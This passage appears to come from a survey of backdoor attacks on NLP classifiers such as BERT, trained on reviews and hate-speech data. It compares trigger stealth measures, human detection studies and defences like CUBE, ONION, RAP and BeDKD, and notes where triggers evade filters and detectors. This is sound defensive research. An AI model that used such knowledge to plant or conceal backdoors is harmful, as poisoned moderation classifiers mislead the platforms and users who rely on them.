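Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, proposed two further measures and applied them to sentiment and toxicity data. One, the detection success rate, estimates how easily software can find the trigger in a text. A program deletes each word in turn and calculates the perplexity of the remaining text. It then flags the 10% of words whose removal leaves the lowest perplexity. Detection succeeds if the trigger is among them.

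They support the method with a proof for a simple language model that predicts each word only from the one before it. If *w* stands between the words *a* and *b*, then

PPL(*T* without *w*) ≤ *C* · [*f*(*w*) / *p*(*a*, *b*)]^(1/(*m*−1)) · PPL(*T*)^(*m*/(*m*−1))

Here *f*(*w*) is the frequency of *w* in the language model's training text, *p*(*a*, *b*) is how often *a* and *b* occur side by side, and *C* is a constant close to 1. For a nonsense token, *f*(*w*) is tiny, and the words on either side formed a normal phrase before the attacker inserted it, so deleting it must lower perplexity sharply. Deleting a normal word usually leaves two words that don't belong together, so perplexity changes little or rises.

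The table shows the results for a rare word and a fixed sentence. The last column gives the false triggered rate, explained below.

| Dataset | Average words per test text | Rare word detected | Fixed sentence detected | False triggered rate, fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 229 | 99.96% | 0.04% | 63.9% |
| Amazon reviews | 78 | 99.5% | 0.02% | 55.2% |
| Yelp reviews | 135 | 98.3% | 0.01% | 72.0% |
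| Abusive tweets | 17 | 69.6% | 0.00% | 88.0% |
| Jigsaw toxic comments | 64 | 70.4% | 1.2% | 99.2% |

The program finds nearly every rare trigger word in reviews but misses about three in ten in toxic text. Yang and colleagues explain that toxic posts already contain rare "dirty words", which can take the trigger's place among the flagged words. Text length could also matter, since 10% of a tweet is only one or two words. But Jigsaw comments are nearly as long on average as Amazon reviews and still have a detection rate 29 points lower, so the vocabulary explanation looks sound, although many of the Jigsaw comments could still be very short.

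The near-zero rates for the fixed sentence are less informative. Yang and colleagues count the trigger sentence as detected only if the program flags more than half of its words. Their trigger for the tweets has ten words and brings a tweet of average length to 27. The program flags only two or three words in a tweet of that length, and detection requires six of the trigger's ten, so the trigger cannot be detected however odd it looks.

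### When part of a trigger is enough

The false triggered rate measures how often ordinary phrases activate the backdoor. Testers insert a phrase that resembles the trigger into all test texts from outside the target class and measure the ASR. The trigger's false triggered rate is the average ASR over several such phrases, which Yang and colleagues choose by hand.

In its main example, one study poisoned BERT on IMDB with the sentence "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend". It then tested shorter sentences that a reviewer might well write.

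| Inserted sentence | Backdoored model's ASR | Clean model's ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Full trigger | 96.0% | 6.2% |
| "I have watched this movie with my friends" | 94.4% | 6.9% |
| "I have watched this movie last weekend" | 92.7% | 6.7% |
| "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" | 39.6% | 5.8% |

The backdoored model would almost certainly classify a negative film review as positive if the reviewer mentioned having seen the film with friends. The clean model's scores show that these phrases don't have this effect without the backdoor. Yang and colleagues found that the output of the backdoored model's final layer depends mostly on the words of the trigger sentence, and that part of the sentence can receive enough weight on its own to change the classification.

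False triggers barely show up in clean accuracy, which was 93.41% for the backdoored model and 93.46% for the clean one, a net difference of about a dozen reviews out of 25,000. The phrases must be rare in the test set, or the scores would differ more. A false triggered rate of 64% applies only to reviews that contain the phrase. To estimate the number of accidental misclassifications, one would have to multiply each phrase's rate by the share of real reviews that contain it, which Yang and colleagues don't measure.

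The average also depends on which phrases the testers choose. Rates for the five IMDB phrases ranged from 12.3% to 94.4%. The average was 75.6% with three phrases, 63.9% with five, and between 64% and 66% with seven or nine.

The toxicity datasets have the highest rates, but they use a different trigger sentence, which begins "Here are my thoughts", so it's unclear from these results whether toxicity classifiers are more prone to false activation. Yang and colleagues designed the SOS attack to avoid false activation, and it lowered the average rate to between 4.1% and 10.3% on all five datasets. On IMDB the rate was 8.4%, close to the clean model's error rate.

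False activation also has different consequences in the two tasks. A customer whose complaint appears as praise may notice and object. If a hateful post stays up because its author used part of the trigger by chance, the author has no reason to complain, and the platform may attribute the mistake to an ordinary weakness of its filter.

### The same triggers on SST-2 and HSOL

Cui and colleagues calculated their three automatic scores for the same four triggers on one sentiment dataset and one toxicity dataset. A small change in perplexity or grammar errors is meant to indicate stealth, and high similarity that the meaning was preserved.

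| Trigger | Perplexity change, SST-2 | Perplexity change, HSOL | Grammar errors added, SST-2 | Grammar errors added, HSOL | Similarity, SST-2 | Similarity, HSOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | +413 | +1,374 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| Fixed sentence | −142 | −174 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 83.8 | 80.2 |
| Syntax | −167 | −103 | 0.71 | 3.30 | 66.5 | 40.2 |
| Style | +228 | −266 | −2.61 | −0.34 | 59.4 | 66.0 |

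A rare word adds over three times as many perplexity points on HSOL as on SST-2, which seems to contradict Yang and colleagues' finding that rare words are harder to detect in toxic text. The two measures answer different questions. The change in perplexity is an absolute number of points, and it is larger for texts that are short or already unpredictable, as tweets tend to be. The detection success rate compares the trigger with the other words in the same text. In a tweet full of rare slang, one more rare token can add many points and still not be the oddest word. For someone trying to find the trigger, the comparison within a text is more relevant. (The toxicity datasets in the two studies also differ.)

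The fixed sentence and the syntax attack both lower perplexity on both datasets, but there are several reasons not to believe that this means the texts are more natural than the originals.

Perplexity measures how hard a text's words are for a language model to predict, averaged over the whole text. "I watch this 3D movie" uses common words in a common order, so adding it to a dense fragment of film criticism lowers the average, even when it interrupts another sentence, because several predictable words can outweigh one awkward join.

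Rewriting can lower perplexity by removing information. In an example from You and Lowd, the syntax attack turned "routine, harmless diversion and little else" into "If it's routine, it's not there," which uses plainer words but means almost nothing. On HSOL, the syntax attack lowers perplexity by 103 points, but it also adds more than three grammar errors to tweets that average 14 words, and similarity falls to 40.

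The original texts may also be unusual. SST-2 stores its sentences in lower case with spaces around the punctuation, and many are fragments. Tweets contain slang and misspellings. Rewriting such text in standard English with a program will often lower its perplexity, but the result may look out of place beside the unedited texts. Among tweets, an unusually low perplexity could be a sign of tampering.

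The toolkit's tests of POR, an attack on general-purpose models, are a more extreme example. Inserting one POR trigger in each HSOL tweet raised perplexity by 2,596 points, while inserting three lowered it by 273. Nobody would find a tweet more natural with three meaningless insertions than with one. If the insertions repeat the same token, perplexity may have fallen because the repetition is easier for the language model to predict. The table with the three-trigger results contains at least one obvious mistake, a change of −83 grammar errors in sentences of about 19 words, so its other figures need some caution too.

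Perplexity is also computed separately for each text. If 500 training reviews contain the same fluent sentence, each may get a good score, but a reader who reads a few dozen of them is likely to notice the repetition. Cui and colleagues recommend judging a released dataset as a whole by reporting the poison rate and whether the labels are correct, but neither measures how often a reader would see the same phrase.

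Similarity scores have the opposite weakness. Inserting a rare word gives the highest score because it leaves all the original words in place, but it is also the easiest trigger to see. A high score suggests that an insertion hasn't changed the meaning, but it doesn't show that the text looks normal.

### What human readers found in film reviews

Yan, Gupta and Ren compared BITE, their attack that uses many ordinary words as triggers, with the style and syntax attacks on SST-2, using one automatic test and three human ones. They measured naturalness with a program trained to judge whether sentences are grammatically acceptable. For the human tests, they recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

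One study measured suspicion by mixing 50 poisoned training sentences from each attack with 150 clean ones and asking five people to sort them into human-written and machine-edited. The score is the macro F1 of the majority vote, and a lower score is better for the attacker. Three people also rated how similar 30 triggered test sentences per attack were to the originals, from 1 (unrelated or hard to understand) to 3 (same meaning). To measure label consistency, annotators labelled 60 triggered test sentences, and the score is the share that kept the original sentiment.

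| Measure | Judge | Style | Syntax | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | Software | 79% | 39% | 60% |
| Suspicion (lower is stealthier) | People | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Similarity, 1 to 3 | People | 2.11 | 1.84 | 2.21 |
| Label consistency | People | 80% | 62% | 78% |

A coin toss for each sentence would give a suspicion score of about 0.47, so the raters did only slightly better than chance against the style attack and much better against the syntax attack. The differences between style and BITE are small, and the two points in label consistency amount to one sentence out of 60. Yan, Gupta and Ren left out attacks triggered by rare words or fixed sentences because such attacks aren't designed to be stealthy, so the study has no conspicuous trigger for comparison.

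Even attacks that produce more natural text can change what a review says. BITE turned "A trashy, exploitative, thoroughly unpleasant experience" into "A very trashy, exploitative, and deeply emotionally charged film." The new sentence reads well, but "deeply emotionally charged" could be praise.

In a larger study for BadNL, Chen, Salem and colleagues had ten people compare 700 texts with their triggered versions. The texts came from IMDB, Amazon reviews and SST-5, which has five grades of sentiment. Each person rated every pair from 0 (a significant change in meaning) to 2 (no change). Triggers designed to preserve meaning scored higher than basic ones, by 82% for character triggers, 216% for word triggers and 167% for sentence triggers. Since no score can exceed 2, the basic word trigger must have averaged below 0.64, closer to a significant change in meaning than to no change. Triggers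 were least noticeable in the middle of a text and most noticeable at the beginning.

All the triggered texts in this study had fooled the classifier, so the results describe successful attacks rather than triggered texts in general. The raters also saw the original beside the altered version, which no moderator or dataset reader would. Their scores are therefore better evidence of whether the text kept its meaning than of whether anyone would notice the trigger.

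Chen and colleagues, who developed Kallima, asked five people to label film review sentences containing each of their triggers. They used 20 clean-label sentences with Kallima's word changes, 20 without them and 20 dirty-label sentences. Label consistency was much higher for both clean-label groups than for the dirty-label group, and the word changes made little difference to it. This supports the claim that Kallima's positive examples still look positive to people, but 20 sentences per group are only enough to show large differences.

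### The attack invisibility rate

You and Lowd designed their human study to test stealth more directly. Seven students, all native English speakers, judged ten attacks on SST-2. Five were existing attacks. One used a fixed sentence as its trigger, one used syntax, and three had the language model Llama 3 rewrite the text in biblical style, in the style of a tweet, or in no particular style. The other five were versions of You and Lowd's own attack, AttrBkd, which also uses a language model, but its trigger is a single feature of style, such as informal language with internet slang.

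The raters worked through three tasks. They labelled 220 sentences as positive, negative or unclear. They then compared 20 original sentences with ten altered versions of each, and rated similarity in meaning and in grammar and style from 1 to 5. In the last task, they saw pages of ten poisoned and ten clean sentences and picked out those that seemed likely to be poisoned. The attack invisibility rate (AIR) comes from this task:

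AIR = poisoned texts that readers missed / all poisoned texts of that attack

Seven people judged 20 poisoned sentences per attack, so each rate is based on up to 140 decisions. The table shows the human results beside the automatic scores. ParaScore is another automatic measure of paraphrase quality, and "similarity" is You and Lowd's version of the encoder score, which has a maximum of 1.

| Attack | Label consistency | Meaning, 1 to 5 | AIR | ParaScore | Similarity | Perplexity change |
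|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 69% | 3.27 | 0.22 | 0.939 | 0.818 | −123 |
| Syntax | 18% | 2.10 | 0.38 | 0.911 | 0.690 | −197 |
| Biblical rewrite | 87% | 3.69 | 0.36 | 0.883 | 0.577 | −271 |
| Tweet-style rewrite | 100% | 3.83 | 0.54 | 0.884 | 0.599 | −245 |
| AttrBkd, informal language | 100% | 3.84 | 0.64 | 0.906 | 0.639 | −143 |
| Rewrite with no set style | 100% | 3.91 | 0.94 | 0.913 | 0.647 | −267 |

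Readers missed the inserted sentence 22% of the time and the informal style 64% of the time (an AIR of 0.64). The rewrite with no set style was almost invisible, but its ASR was only 11%. It has little for a reader to spot or a classifier to learn. The informal style still had an ASR of 97%, so greater stealth does not reduce attack success by a fixed amount.

AIR is the share of poisoned sentences that readers fail to flag. It ignores clean sentences flagged by mistake, so a reader who flagged nothing would give every attack a 1, and one who flagged everything would give every attack a 0. You and Lowd therefore compare each AIR with the share of clean sentences that readers correctly left unflagged. If the two are equal, readers can't tell poisoned sentences from clean ones.

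An AIR of 0.64 may also protect the attacker less than it appears to. The attack poisoned 5% of the training data, so a developer who read 100 random sentences would see about five poisoned ones. If the developer had a 64% chance of missing each, the chance of missing all five would be about 11%. But the students knew they were looking for poison, had seen examples, and were reading pages on which half the sentences were poisoned. A developer with no such warning would probably miss more, and might dismiss a single odd sentence as clumsy writing.

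The label consistency figures should be read with more caution than the AIR. Only 18% of the syntax attack's sentences had a sentiment matching their label, compared with 62% in the BITE study. Part of the gap may arise because You and Lowd allowed the answer "unclear", which would often be the right answer for a garbled paraphrase. Their samples were also very small. They dropped sentences with missing answers, and the percentages suggest that about 13 to 17 remained in each sample, so one sentence can move a score by six to eight points. Even clean sentences matched their labels only 93% of the time.

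Both studies nevertheless rank the syntax attack last for preserving sentiment. This also matters for the attack success rate of a supposedly clean-label attack, because poisoned sentences that no longer look positive but are still labeled "positive" work like dirty-label examples.

### Where readers and automatic scores disagree

Of the ten attacks in the study by You and Lowd, the fixed sentence has the highest ParaScore and the highest similarity, but readers detected it most easily. The syntax attack has a slightly higher ParaScore than the informal style, but readers gave it 2.10 for meaning and the informal style 3.84. All ten attacks lowered perplexity, so by that measure they look more natural than real film reviews, but their AIRs range from 0.22 to 0.94.

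Rank correlation gives a rough idea of how closely each automatic score agrees with AIR across the ten attacks. It would be 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, and is about 0.5 for perplexity, 0.1 for ParaScore and −0.1 for similarity. With only ten attacks, even 0.5 could be due to chance. ParaScore's correlation rises to about 0.5 if the fixed sentence is left out, so it fails mainly when comparing an insertion with a rewrite and may be more useful for comparing rewrites.

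In the BadNL study, software and human readers disagreed for a simpler reason. One of the study's triggers is a zero-width character, which doesn't appear on the screen. Readers gave it the best score of all seven triggers because the texts with and without it looked identical. The encoder gave character triggers the lowest scores, probably because it couldn't recognise a word with a hidden character inside it. Platform staff who check posts only by eye would miss this trigger, but a program that lists unusual characters would find it immediately.

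Some recent studies replace human readers with a language model. *AutoBackdoor* (2025), which concerns instructions to chatbots, used GPT-4 to rate how well each poisoned instruction hides its trigger, on a scale from 1 to 5. Such ratings are cheap and, unlike perplexity, take a text's meaning into account, but they still have to be checked against human judgments.

The human test in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) avoids the false-alarm problem in AIR. For each of four backdoors in language models, 34 people saw five texts and had to pick the one with the trigger, so their scores couldn't differ merely because some people flagged more texts than others. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, and people did worse than that on the two backdoors that used a topic as the trigger.

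### What nobody measured for hateful posts

None of the four human studies of classifiers described here used hate speech data. Yan, Gupta and Ren attacked the HateSpeech dataset and Kallima attacked OLID, but both collected human ratings only on SST-2, Kallima because of the cost. BadNL used only reviews. You and Lowd also attacked news topics and blog posts sorted by the author's age, but their raters saw only film reviews.

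The results may not carry over from film reviews to tweets, because readers judge a text by what they expect to find in it. A stray "cf" stands out in a film review but could pass for a typing error in a tweet with abbreviations and misspellings. Yang and colleagues found lower detection rates for toxic text, which is consistent with this, but they tested a program rather than human readers.

Posts that a rewriting attack has put into biblical English or given a tidy subordinate clause would probably look stranger on a forum full of slang than among film reviews. The informal style that was hard to notice in SST-2 should be even harder to notice among tweets, but it would make a poor trigger there because many ordinary posts already have it and would set off the backdoor.

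Tweets would also be harder to prepare for raters. You and Lowd had a language model correct the capitalization, spacing and punctuation in all their sentences to make them easy to read. Correcting tweets this way would remove much of what makes them look like tweets, which is what a reader would judge the trigger against.

Hateful posts also need their own test of label consistency, because a rewrite may score as similar to the original post even if it drops the one slur that made the post hateful. Human raters would need to judge whether each triggered post is still hateful. They would also need to rate untampered posts, mixed in with the triggered ones, to measure how often they disagree with the dataset's labels when nothing has been changed.

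## Tests with a defender present

Nearly every attack success rate (ASR) given so far comes from a test in which nobody looked for the backdoor. The victim trained on everything the attacker supplied, and the classifier received the triggered texts without any screening. Such a rate is usually an upper bound on the attack's success against a victim who takes precautions.

The possible precautions depend on what the defender has. A developer with the training data can remove suspicious examples before training. A developer who downloaded a finished model can inspect each text as it arrives, or test the whole model and refuse to use it. Any such filter can make two kinds of error:

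false acceptance rate (FAR) = triggered texts that the filter passes / all triggered texts

false rejection rate (FRR) = ordinary texts that the filter rejects / all ordinary texts

Cui and colleagues include these errors in the usual scores by counting a rejected triggered text as a failed attack and a rejected ordinary text as a misclassification. ASR therefore can't exceed FAR, and clean accuracy can't exceed 100% minus FRR. Counting rejected ordinary texts as errors is a little harsh for a moderation system, where staff could read the rejected posts, though that would take time.

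### Removing poisoned examples before training

CUBE, the defence that Cui and colleagues propose, relies on a side effect of poisoning. A model trained on poisoned data recognises the poisoned texts by their trigger, so its internal representations of them are close together and away from those of ordinary texts.

1. The defender trains a model on all the suspect data and records its internal representation of every training text.
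2. A program compresses each representation to ten numbers and groups texts that lie close together.
3. For each label, the defender keeps the largest group and discards the rest, on the assumption that ordinary texts outnumber poisoned ones.
4. The defender trains the final classifier on the remaining texts.

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (Chen and Dai, 2020) describes BKI, an older method that looks for the trigger words themselves. BKI scores each word by how much it changes an LSTM's internal state. It then collects the highest-scoring words from every training text and picks out one that is frequent, scores high on average and appears with a single label. The defender deletes every text with that keyword and retrains the model. BKI removed at least 91% of the poisoned texts in tests on film reviews and three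 topic datasets, but Chen and Dai didn't try it on hate speech.

Cui and colleagues compared both methods on BERT with 10% mixed-label poison. The table gives ASR, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | Defence | Rare word | Fixed sentence | Syntax | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | None | 100% (91.2%) | 100% (91.2%) | 86.1% (90.8%) | 77.3% (90.3%) |
| SST-2 | BKI | 15.8% (89.8%) | 33.6% (90.7%) | 88.5% (89.1%) | 81.6% (89.5%) |
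| SST-2 | CUBE | 15.9% (90.2%) | 24.0% (90.3%) | 45.6% (91.3%) | 22.4% (91.3%) |
| HSOL | None | 99.8% (95.7%) | 100% (95.3%) | 98.2% (95.5%) | 70.4% (94.5%) |
| HSOL | BKI | 100% (96.0%) | 100% (95.6%) | 98.2% (95.3%) | 71.1% (94.2%) |
| HSOL | CUBE | 100% (95.1%) | 5.0% (94.9%) | 10.5% (94.8%) | 5.9% (95.3%) |

On SST-2, CUBE cuts the rare-word attack's success rate to within four points of the clean-model floor of 12.3%. On HSOL, it cuts three of the four attacks almost to the clean-model floor, but the rare word, the crudest trigger, still succeeds 100% of the time. Clean accuracy remains at 95.1%, so CUBE can't have discarded most of the ordinary tweets. The clustering program probably grouped the poisoned tweets with the ordinary ones, and CUBE kept both.

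BKI works against the two inserted triggers on SST-2 but has no effect on HSOL, possibly because HSOL's tweets were collected by searching for terms in a hate speech lexicon. Many of the tweets therefore share a few strongly loaded words, which could rank above the trigger in BKI's list.

A developer usually doesn't know whether a dataset contains poison, so it also matters how much a defence lowers accuracy when the training data is clean. CUBE lowered the accuracy of models trained on clean data by about half a point on both datasets.

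### Inspecting each incoming text

*ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) is designed to delete the trigger before the text reaches the classifier. GPT-2 computes the perplexity *p*₀ of the whole text, then the perplexity *p*ᵢ of the text without its *i*-th word. The difference *p*₀ − *p*ᵢ is that word's suspicion score. ONION removes every word whose score exceeds a threshold.

STRIP, by Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019), makes many copies of a text and replaces some of the words in each. The predictions for an ordinary text should vary as its words change. If they hardly vary, STRIP flags the text as containing a trigger.

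*RAP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses the same insight, that the trigger overrides the words around it, but with a single altered copy of the text. In one test, a backdoored model trained on product reviews gave the target label to 99.6% of random word strings that contained the trigger. A change that would lower the model's confidence in an ordinary text should therefore have little effect on a triggered one.

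1. The defender chooses a label to protect, such as "inoffensive", and a rare word to serve as a probe.
2. Let *d*(*x*) be the drop in the probability of the protected label when the probe joins text *x*. The defender adjusts only the probe's internal representation, using clean texts of the protected class, to minimise the average of max(0, *c*(low) − *d*) + max(0, *d* − *c*(up)). This keeps the drop between a lower limit *c*(low), for example 0.1, and an upper limit *c*(up).
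3. The defender sets a threshold that a chosen share of clean texts, such as 1%, fall below.
4. In use, whenever the classifier returns the protected label, the defender adds the probe and runs the classifier again. If the probability falls by less than the threshold, RAP rejects the text.

RAP needs two predictions per text. ONION needs a perplexity calculation for every word, which means more than 200 for a typical IMDB review.

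Cui and colleagues tested all three against the same poisoned models as before:

| Dataset | Defence | Rare word | Fixed sentence | Syntax | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | ONION | 20.5% (86.7%) | 95.5% (87.3%) | 92.7% (84.0%) | 82.6% (84.2%) |
| SST-2 | STRIP | 94.1% (87.4%) | 97.5% (89.0%) | 86.4% (89.0%) | 78.4% (90.3%) |
| SST-2 | RAP | 91.0% (88.7%) | 45.9% (65.8%) | 31.6% (88.7%) | 52.1% (52.0%) |
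| HSOL | ONION | 24.0% (88.9%) | 97.3% (89.2%) | 95.2% (88.2%) | 68.8% (87.8%) |
| HSOL | STRIP | 96.8% (93.0%) | 97.4% (93.2%) | 98.6% (94.2%) | 67.9% (93.9%) |
| HSOL | RAP | 3.6% (48.3%) | 76.3% (47.5%) | 3.4% (60.3%) | 3.4% (47.4%) |

ONION stops most rare-word attacks but few others. On SST-2 it raised the ASR of the syntax attack from 86.1% to 92.7%, probably because deleting words from an already garbled paraphrase causes further errors. The ASR measured without a defense is therefore not always the highest.

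RAP gives a low ASR on HSOL, but clean accuracy is near 48%, and the low ASR may not be due to detecting triggers. Cui and colleagues' percentages fit a test set with 1,242 tweets outside the target class and 1,243 in it. RAP's false rejection rate was 48% for the rare word and 50% for the fixed sentence and the style attack, which is about the size of one whole class. Since RAP examines only texts with the protected label, it may have rejected nearly every ordinary inoffensive tweet along with the triggered ones. Alternatively, the toolkit may also have applied the probe to toxic tweets. Their probability of being inoffensive is already near zero and can't fall further, so RAP would wrongly flag them as triggered.

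The attack success rates (ASR) reported for the syntax attack under RAP contradict RAP's detection rates. On SST-2, RAP let through 97% of the rewritten sentences, so it can't have cut ASR from 86.1% to 31.6%. On HSOL it let through 54%, which should leave an ASR of at least 52%, but the reported figure is 3.4%.

### Why the original results look so much better

Yang and colleagues report far better results for RAP. They compared it with ONION and STRIP on three sets of reviews and two sets of toxic posts, with every method set to reject about 1% of clean texts. These are the false acceptance rates for a rare-word trigger:

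| Dataset | STRIP | ONION | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.9% | 7.7% | 0.2% |
| Yelp reviews | 31.4% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Amazon reviews | 5.1% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| Abusive tweets | 10.8% | 52.2% | 0.0% |
| Jigsaw toxic comments | 72.8% | 27.7% | 0.0% |

In 14 of 15 combinations of these datasets and three kinds of attack, RAP let through at most 1.4% of triggered texts. When Cui and colleagues reran RAP, it let through 91% of SST-2 sentences with a rare-word trigger. The two groups used different datasets, and Yang and colleagues calculate both error rates only over texts that the classifier gives the protected label. Neither difference seems enough to explain the gap, so the implementation or its settings may be partly responsible.

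STRIP also did much worse in other researchers' tests than in its inventors' own. The journal version, *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2022), reports an average FAR of 1.1% on text when the method rejects 3% of clean inputs. Cui and colleagues measured an FAR of 94% to 100% on SST-2 and HSOL. Yang and colleagues suggest that STRIP is weak because its inventors assumed several trigger words per text. If there is only one, STRIP often replaces it while making the copies, and the predictions then vary as they do for an ordinary text.

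ONION's results differ between the two tasks because it deletes rare swear words and slurs from offensive posts as well as triggers, and the classifier then labels what is left inoffensive. The defence can thus cause the misclassification the attacker wants. Cui and colleagues' figures show a milder version of this effect. After ONION, with the clean-model floors subtracted, the rare-word attack keeps 8 points of its ASR on SST-2 and 16 on HSOL.

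Researchers also disagree about whether ONION can protect long texts. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) found it useless on IMDB, because removing one word from a long review hardly changes the perplexity. Yang and colleagues, however, measured a false acceptance rate of only 7.7% on IMDB. They set the threshold separately for each dataset, and a lower threshold for long reviews would make up for the smaller changes in perplexity.

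### The defender's accuracy loss

In these tests on SST-2 and HSOL, none of the four attacks lowered clean accuracy by more than 1.6 points. ONION lowered the accuracy of the same poisoned models by 3.9 to 7.3 points, and RAP lowered it by 2 to 48 points. STRIP lowered it by at most 3.8 points but stopped almost nothing. ONION also lowered the accuracy of models with no backdoor, by 4.3 points on SST-2 and 7.4 on HSOL.

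An attacker who uses a rare trigger loses little clean accuracy because the trigger seldom occurs in ordinary texts. A defender who inspects incoming texts, however, has to examine all of them, and the great majority have not been tampered with. On HSOL, the ONION filter prevents about 76 errors per 100 posts with a rare-word trigger and causes about 7 per 100 ordinary posts. It therefore reduces total errors only when more than about one post in 12 contains the trigger. A platform under occasional attack would make more wrong decisions with the filter than without it, though it might accept the extra errors if the attacker's posts were unusually harmful.

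CUBE largely avoids this problem. Its accuracy losses were about a point or less, because it removes examples once, before training, and doesn't interfere with the classifier afterwards. But it requires the poisoned dataset, which someone who downloads a finished model doesn't have.

### Mixing and shuffling training texts

Shen and colleagues try to stop the model from learning a syntax or style trigger in the first place. Their defence, Trigger Breaker, doesn't search for poisoned examples. It changes all the training examples in two ways. Mixing takes the internal representations *v*₁ and *v*₂ of two texts, with labels *y*₁ and *y*₂, and trains the classifier on their averages:

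*v* = (*v*₁ + *v*₂)/2, *y* = (*y*₁ + *y*₂)/2

Shuffling puts the words of a sentence in random order, which destroys its syntax but leaves its vocabulary intact.

Because rewriting can fool a clean model, Shen and colleagues measured the defence with ASRD, the gap between the poisoned model's ASR and the clean model's. These are the results for the syntax attack:

| Dataset | Model | ASRD without defence, in points | ASRD with Trigger Breaker | Clean accuracy with Trigger Breaker |
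|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | LSTM | 45.5 | 15.8 | 76.2% |
| SST-2 | BERT | 72.7 | 17.7 | 90.5% |
| OLID | LSTM | 93.0 | 24.6 | 77.3% |
| OLID | BERT | 95.4 | 23.1 | 82.0% |

The defence removes roughly two thirds to three quarters of the backdoor's effect, but much of the attack can remain. BERT's floor for this trigger on SST-2 was 25.5%, so if the defence didn't change the floor, about 43% of the rewritten sentences still got the target label. Mixing or shuffling alone was slightly less effective, leaving an ASRD of about 22 points for BERT on SST-2.

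Shen and colleagues' comparison with the rival method, ONION, is not informative. Their ASRD scores for ONION match the undefended scores to the second decimal place for every model and dataset. ONION deletes words, which would almost certainly change some predictions, so the ONION column probably repeats the undefended results.

The test excludes HateSpeech because the style attack's ASRD there was so low, but that figure depends on a doubtful floor. It is therefore unclear whether mixing and shuffling would protect a classifier trained on HateSpeech.

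### Screening a whole model

A developer who downloads a classifier may want to check it for a backdoor before using it. Some detectors search for a short string that turns many clean texts into one label and treat an unusually effective string as a sign of tampering. Others are classifiers trained to tell backdoored models from clean ones by statistics of the models' weights. Lyu adds two approaches, one based on words that draw an abnormal share of the model's attention and the other on the model's final output scores.

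Yan and colleagues tested two string-searching detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, and a weight-based one, Meta Classifier. On 140 sentiment models from a public competition, the three detectors recognised 69% to 81% of the backdoored models. PICCOLO wrongly flagged 4% of the clean models, DBS 17% and Meta Classifier 0%.

Most shared models are presumably clean, so false alarms can outnumber correct warnings even when a detector flags a much smaller percentage of clean models than of backdoored ones. Suppose one model in 100 has a backdoor and a developer screens 1,000 with DBS. It would flag about 7 of the 10 backdoored models and 168 of the 990 clean ones, so only 4% of its warnings would be right.

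Yan and colleagues then varied how intensively the attacker trains on the poisoned data by changing the poison rate, the learning rate and the length of training. They attacked RoBERTa on SST-2 and HateSpeech (which they call HSOL) with a rare word, a fixed sentence and a syntax trigger. Both lighter and heavier training than is typical made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. In the most extreme case, Meta Classifier's detection rate on HateSpeech fell from 100% to 0%.

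Clean accuracy stayed between 91% and 95% throughout. Light training gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 74% to 75% on SST-2 and 78% to 91% on HateSpeech, and heavy training gave 100% in all but one case.

The detectors were unreliable even on models trained in the typical way. PICCOLO recognised 81% of the backdoored sentiment models in the competition but almost none of those that Yan and colleagues trained on SST-2. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on a model from an unknown source, because the attacker had no reason to keep to the benchmark's settings. Yan and colleagues used only one victim model. They also calculated detection rates only for backdoored models, so their experiments don't show whether false alarms changed too.

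### A 2025 defence tested on reviews and offensive tweets

*BeDKD* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports the lowest scores on both tasks with a defense in place. Its method starts from a poisoned model, the model's training data and a few texts known to be clean.

1. The defender copies the poisoned model and trains the copy on the clean texts with deliberately wrong labels, while keeping its internal representations close to the original's. The copy unlearns the ordinary task but mostly keeps the backdoor.
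2. The defender runs both models on the suspect training data. On ordinary texts their predictions now differ, so a text on which they still agree is probably poisoned.
3. The defender trains a second copy of the poisoned model in alternating rounds. It learns to match the original on clean texts and to depart from it on the poisoned ones.

Comparing the two models misses many poisoned texts, including 42% of those with a syntax trigger and 50% of those with a style trigger on SST-2. This does little harm, because the last step needs only 32 poisoned examples, which it uses along with 320 clean examples per class.

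The main experiments attack BERT. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) before and after the defence, with clean accuracy in brackets. Models trained on untampered data scored 92.0% on SST-2 and 82.8% on OLID.

| Trigger | SST-2, before | SST-2, after | OLID, before | OLID, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% (91.6%) | 0.0% (90.1%) | 100% (84.0%) | 0.0% (80.8%) |
| Fixed sentence | 100% (91.6%) | 0.0% (91.2%) | 100% (82.0%) | 0.0% (81.3%) |
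| Syntax | 95.3% (91.5%) | 2.5% (90.5%) | 99.6% (82.7%) | 1.7% (79.9%) |
| Style | 85.1% (90.1%) | 4.9% (90.6%) | 92.6% (79.7%) | 2.9% (84.3%) |
| Generated text with a set attribute | 96.0% (91.9%) | 0.2% (90.5%) | 97.4% (79.0%) | 2.3% (82.8%) |
| ChatGPT rewrite | 99.3% (83.1%) | 3.2% (90.3%) | 97.3% (74.0%) | 0.8% (83.4%) |

Average ASR fell to 1.8% on SST-2 and 1.3% on OLID. The next-best defence, W2SDefense, left averages of 27.3% and 17.6%. Wu and colleagues write that the other defences fail on OLID because the dataset is small, but W2SDefense did better there than on SST-2.

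The clean texts don't have to come from the same source as the model's training data. When Wu and colleagues defended OLID models with clean posts from HateSpeech, average ASR fell from 96.3% to 1.0% and accuracy only from 82.1% to 81.7%. The number of clean texts matters more. After the syntax attack, accuracy on SST-2 was 90.5% with 320 clean texts per class and 85.1% with 80.

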